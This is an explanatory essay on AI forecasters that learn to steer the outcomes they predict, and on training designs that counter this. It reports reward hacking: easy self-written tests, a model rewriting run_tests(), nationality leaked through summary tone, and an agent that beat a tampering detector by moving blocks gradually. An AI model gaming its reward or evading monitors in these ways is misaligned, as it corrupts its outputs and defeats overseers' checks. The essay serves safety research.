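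Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, the companies earned between 0 and 25. If people saw it, a company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the predicted profit. The network's error fell to zero in the erasure episodes but not in the others. For a company that would have earned 6, the network learns to predict 6, and publishing that prediction raises the profit to 7.8. The only accurate public forecast would have been 10.5. Across all 26 companies, a network that perfectly predicts profits when nobody sees its predictions has a mean squared error of about 19 when people do see them.

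This kind of error can be useful, because someone who asks about a coming disaster may want to know what will happen if nobody acts, so that they can prevent it. But a reader who wants to know what will happen gets a wrong forecast.

The method also discards most of the training signal. FutureWorld gets outcomes on time for about 320 questions a day, so if developers hid 1% of answers, only about three questions a day would produce a reward. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the system's planning model. Developers never have to hide a real answer, but the forecasts depend on how well the planning model represents a world without those forecasts.

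Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle can act only through its answers. A forecaster with other tools, such as a fan, could still gain by using them in erasure episodes, when its answer is hidden. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first might then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.

Their other design limits the oracle to a short list of safe answers. A forecast in whole percentages already comes close to this, with only 101 possible values. The limit prevents long, persuasive messages, but a single-number forecast can still be self-fulfilling.

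### Keeping the reward from reaching the lever

A developer can also leave the predictor able to influence events but change what training gives credit for. For the published forecast, the simplest method is to compute the gradient with the outcome held fixed, which removes any reward for making the event rarer. Oesterheld and colleagues find a similar effect in a model of a prediction market, where prices end up close to honest forecasts if each trader has little weight.

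However, this update trains only the stated number, not the research behind it. Developers could train the research on settled questions and use the fixed-outcome update on live ones, but the predictor would then learn nothing from live events about how to do research.

#### Approving one action while taking another

*Decoupled approval* separates the action that affects the world from the action that training evaluates. In the version from *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the agent samples two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, and a supervisor rates the other. Training reinforces only the rated action. If the action the agent carries out tampers with the feedback by adding the same amount to every rating, that amount favours no particular action and cancels on average.

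Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The feedback passed through pairs of blocks. The distance between the two blocks in a pair encoded a number, so an agent could change its feedback by pushing the blocks.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
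| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward that the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The two approval rows use policy gradients. Most of the improvement came from replacing long-term reward with approval, and decoupling reduced tampering to the level of the agent that couldn't alter its reward. But the approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, so it was far more reliable than a person judging research plans would be.

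Developers might want to keep the Brier score and borrow only the decoupling, by letting one rollout act and scoring another rollout's forecast on the result. This breaks the assumption that tampering changes every rating equally, because running the fan improves the score of a 95% forecast much more than that of a 50% forecast. In the two-option model, if the policy runs the fan in a share p of rollouts, the event's chance is 0.5 + 0.45p. Running the fan and forecasting 95% then scores better than the honest option only when p is above one half, so decoupling would suppress a method of influence that the policy rarely used but reinforce one that was already common.

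#### Crediting each step separately

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is meant to address influence that takes several steps. It trains each step on that step's own reward plus an overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be later, and excludes rewards from later steps. A forecaster's fan call would receive only the overseer's rating, and the Brier score would go to the forecast.

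In the main MONA experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code, partly to pass those tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were correct but very easy, which raised its measured reward and produced bad code. With MONA, the model earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. Models trained with either method tried writing easy tests, but only ordinary training reinforced this strategy. This is the clearest experimental case of a model trying an exploit without learning to use it.

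The protection depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. In a second task, the model summarised loan applications and then decided on them, and using the applicant's nationality would have raised its score. Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval of each summary on how well a frozen copy of the model decided after reading it, but the model learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone. A forecaster's developers would make the same mistake if they approved tool calls according to how well an older version forecast afterwards. The older version would see the fan running, forecast a warm day and usually be right.

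MONA doesn't help when a single step both influences the event and earns the reward, as publishing a forecast can. It also limits what the agent can learn, because an overseer will not approve a good research step that looks pointless. Context swapping has a similar gap.

### Exploring less

Fewer rollouts mean fewer chances to sample a lever, but also proportionally fewer chances to find better research. The KL penalty is more selective because it falls most heavily on actions the reference model rarely takes. If the reference model takes an action with probability π, the penalty for always taking it is β × ln(1/π), where β is the penalty's weight. For a fan call with a probability of 1%, the penalty is 4.6β, so β must exceed 0.044 to outweigh the strong lever's gain of 0.2025.

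The penalty is weaker in unfamiliar situations. If the reference model gives a new fan tool a 10% chance of use, β must be above 0.088 to have the same effect. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) consider a reference model that imitates trusted people. In an unprecedented situation, an imitator whose probabilities reflect its uncertainty can't rule out actions that those people would never take, and reinforcement learning can exploit this. They prove that a policy can get close to the highest possible reward with only a small divergence from an ideal imitator, however much data the imitator has seen.

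Another difficulty is that questions share the model's parameters. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer for each problem. Because both earn the same reward, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is unchanged at the theoretical optimum under a KL penalty. In training without the penalty, that share fell from about 13% to 2.5% when each problem had a different accepted wrong answer. When all 64 problems had the same accepted wrong answer, the share ended at 16% on average, although results varied widely between runs. At a learning rate three times higher, all ten runs amplified the shared error.

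Training on a problem where an answer is rejected makes that answer less likely on every problem, and training on one where it is accepted makes it more likely. A forecaster might therefore unlearn a way of influencing readings that works at one weather station, but learn one that works at most of them. Unlike the accepted wrong answers, though, influencing a reading can earn more reward than an honest forecast, so even the theoretically optimal policy would favour it.

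#### Agents that avoid the unprecedented

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that avoids new kinds of events. The agent keeps its most probable models of the world until their combined probability reaches, say, 95%, and judges each plan by the model that predicts the least reward for it. If one of those models implies that running a fan ends all future reward, an agent that has never seen a fan run has no evidence against this, so it avoids the fan. If a trusted mentor seems likely to do much better, the agent lets the mentor choose the action.

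Designers can provably make the agent's chance of causing any given unprecedented event as small as they want by having it cover a larger share of its beliefs. This holds for a broad class of events, including ones the designers never thought to list. The agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and almost stops asking for help. It can also do better, for example by learning to favour the more rewarding of two safe actions when the mentor chooses between them by tossing a coin.

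The calculation is intractable except for very simple sets of models, so nobody could train a language-model forecaster this way directly. Relying on precedent also doesn't prevent ordinary forms of influence. If the mentor has already published forecasts that moved events, publishing another would not be unprecedented.

A designer who wants a guarantee of finding the best strategy has to give up this caution. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents guaranteed to become optimal eventually in any world that a computer could simulate. Such an agent must keep trying every sequence of actions, because if it stopped trying one, it would never find out whether another attempt would bring maximum reward forever. Cohen, Catt and Hutter conclude that any event that remains possible, including the agent's own destruction,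 will eventually happen. Their proof assumes that the agent can't reach near-maximum reward forever in the world it is actually in.

A forecaster guaranteed to find the best research strategy in every possible world would also be guaranteed to try every way to influence events that remained available. No finite training run provides that guarantee, so the theorem doesn't show that useful exploration has to uncover influence. Cohen, Catt and Hutter offer an alternative called Mentee, which lets a mentor do the exploring when the expected information gain is high. Mentee has a weaker guarantee, which is that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor.

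### Penalising known exploits

Developers who know about an exploit can penalise it or use *screening*, which leaves the offending rollouts out of the update. A benchmark compared these methods on a loophole, also used in *SimHack*, that lets a model write its own run_tests() function. A four-billion-parameter model initially tried this in 0.09% of answers. After 200 steps of ordinary GRPO, it exploited the loophole in about 79% of answers to new problems.

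With a perfect monitor, penalties kept hacking near zero and screening kept it to 0.9%. Both also produced models that programmed slightly better than a model trained without the loophole. Screening was less reliable because it didn't discourage related behaviour, so the model kept writing its own test function alongside correct solutions.

Imperfect monitors gave mixed results. A monitor that read the model's internal activations was only 80% accurate during training, but penalties based on it prevented hacking completely. When the researchers made the perfect monitor wrong 10% of the time, the model still learned to hack in one run with penalties. A hack earned 0.5 when caught and 3.5 when missed, so hacking averaged 0.8, more than the 0.5 that a wrong answer earned for its format. Subtracting another point for caught hacks would have lowered the average to −0.1, but it would also have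 increased the penalty for innocent answers that the monitor wrongly flagged. *Inoculation prompting* tells the model during training that the exploit is acceptable, which is intended to keep the hacking from carrying over to ordinary prompts. It worked in some runs and failed almost completely in others.

For the strong lever, a penalty P that a monitor applies to a share c of uses removes the average gain only if

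c × P > 0.2025

A penalty of 0.225 is enough if the monitor catches 90% of uses, but it must be above 2 if the monitor catches only 10%. If nobody has listed the lever, c is zero and no penalty works. Blocking known exploits can also direct training towards unknown ones, as happened in the hockey game and with the mathematics judges.

A monitor that seems to catch all tampering can fail once an agent is trained against it. Uesato and colleagues' detector caught all the tampering by an agent trained without it. But an agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. The researchers suggest using a detector to decide whether to deploy a system, because this doesn't train the agent to evade it.

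### An audit before training

Before training a forecaster on live events, developers could estimate which ways of influencing outcomes it is likely to learn. For each type of question, they would list what could change the recorded answer, including the published forecast, messages, trades, devices and edits to the data source. They would then sample the starting policy under the real training prompt and count how often it used each method. Finally, they would estimate how much each method affects the outcome and how much it would raise the score of a matching forecast.

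The table applies this to three hypothetical levers in a run of 10,240 scored rollouts, or about eight days of FutureWorld. Each event starts with a 50% chance of happening. The last column shows how many times the predictor must use a lever and make a matching forecast before the average gain exceeds twice its standard error.

| Lever | Chance after use | Questions where it works | Use on those questions | Expected uses in the run | Uses before the gain stands out |
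|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan at a station | 95% | 2% | 0.5% | 1 | 4 |
| Trade in a thin market | 80% | 5% | 0.1% | 0.5 | 28 |
| Public message | 52% | 30% | 3% | 92 | 10,000 |

The policy uses the public message most, but the fan is the greater concern. If exploration made every lever ten times as common, the fan's expected uses would rise from one to ten, while the other two levers would stay well below their numbers in the last column. Passing that number isn't enough to make a lever a habit. In the mathematics experiments, forming a habit took hundreds of rewarded samples. But developers can use the number to decide which levers to study first. *Wrong the Same Way* suggests also checking whether a lever works across many questions.

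There is some evidence that measurements at the start of training can predict the result. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports that, in 33 of 39 runs, the direction of GRPO's average push at the starting checkpoint correctly predicted whether an audit design would suppress reward hacking.

The developers would then repeat the measurements under the planned exploration settings. A higher sampling temperature changes the policy's behaviour immediately, but an entropy or novelty bonus changes it only through training. To test a bonus, the developers would need short training runs in a simulator where the levers work, and would measure the policy's use of the levers at several points during each run.

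The audit would miss any lever not on its list. It could also miss very rare levers, which might not appear in any sample of practical size. Payoffs may be even harder to measure, because finding out how much a public message changes an event could require sending messages and watching real events. A forecaster might also become influential only after the audit, once enough people act on its forecasts.
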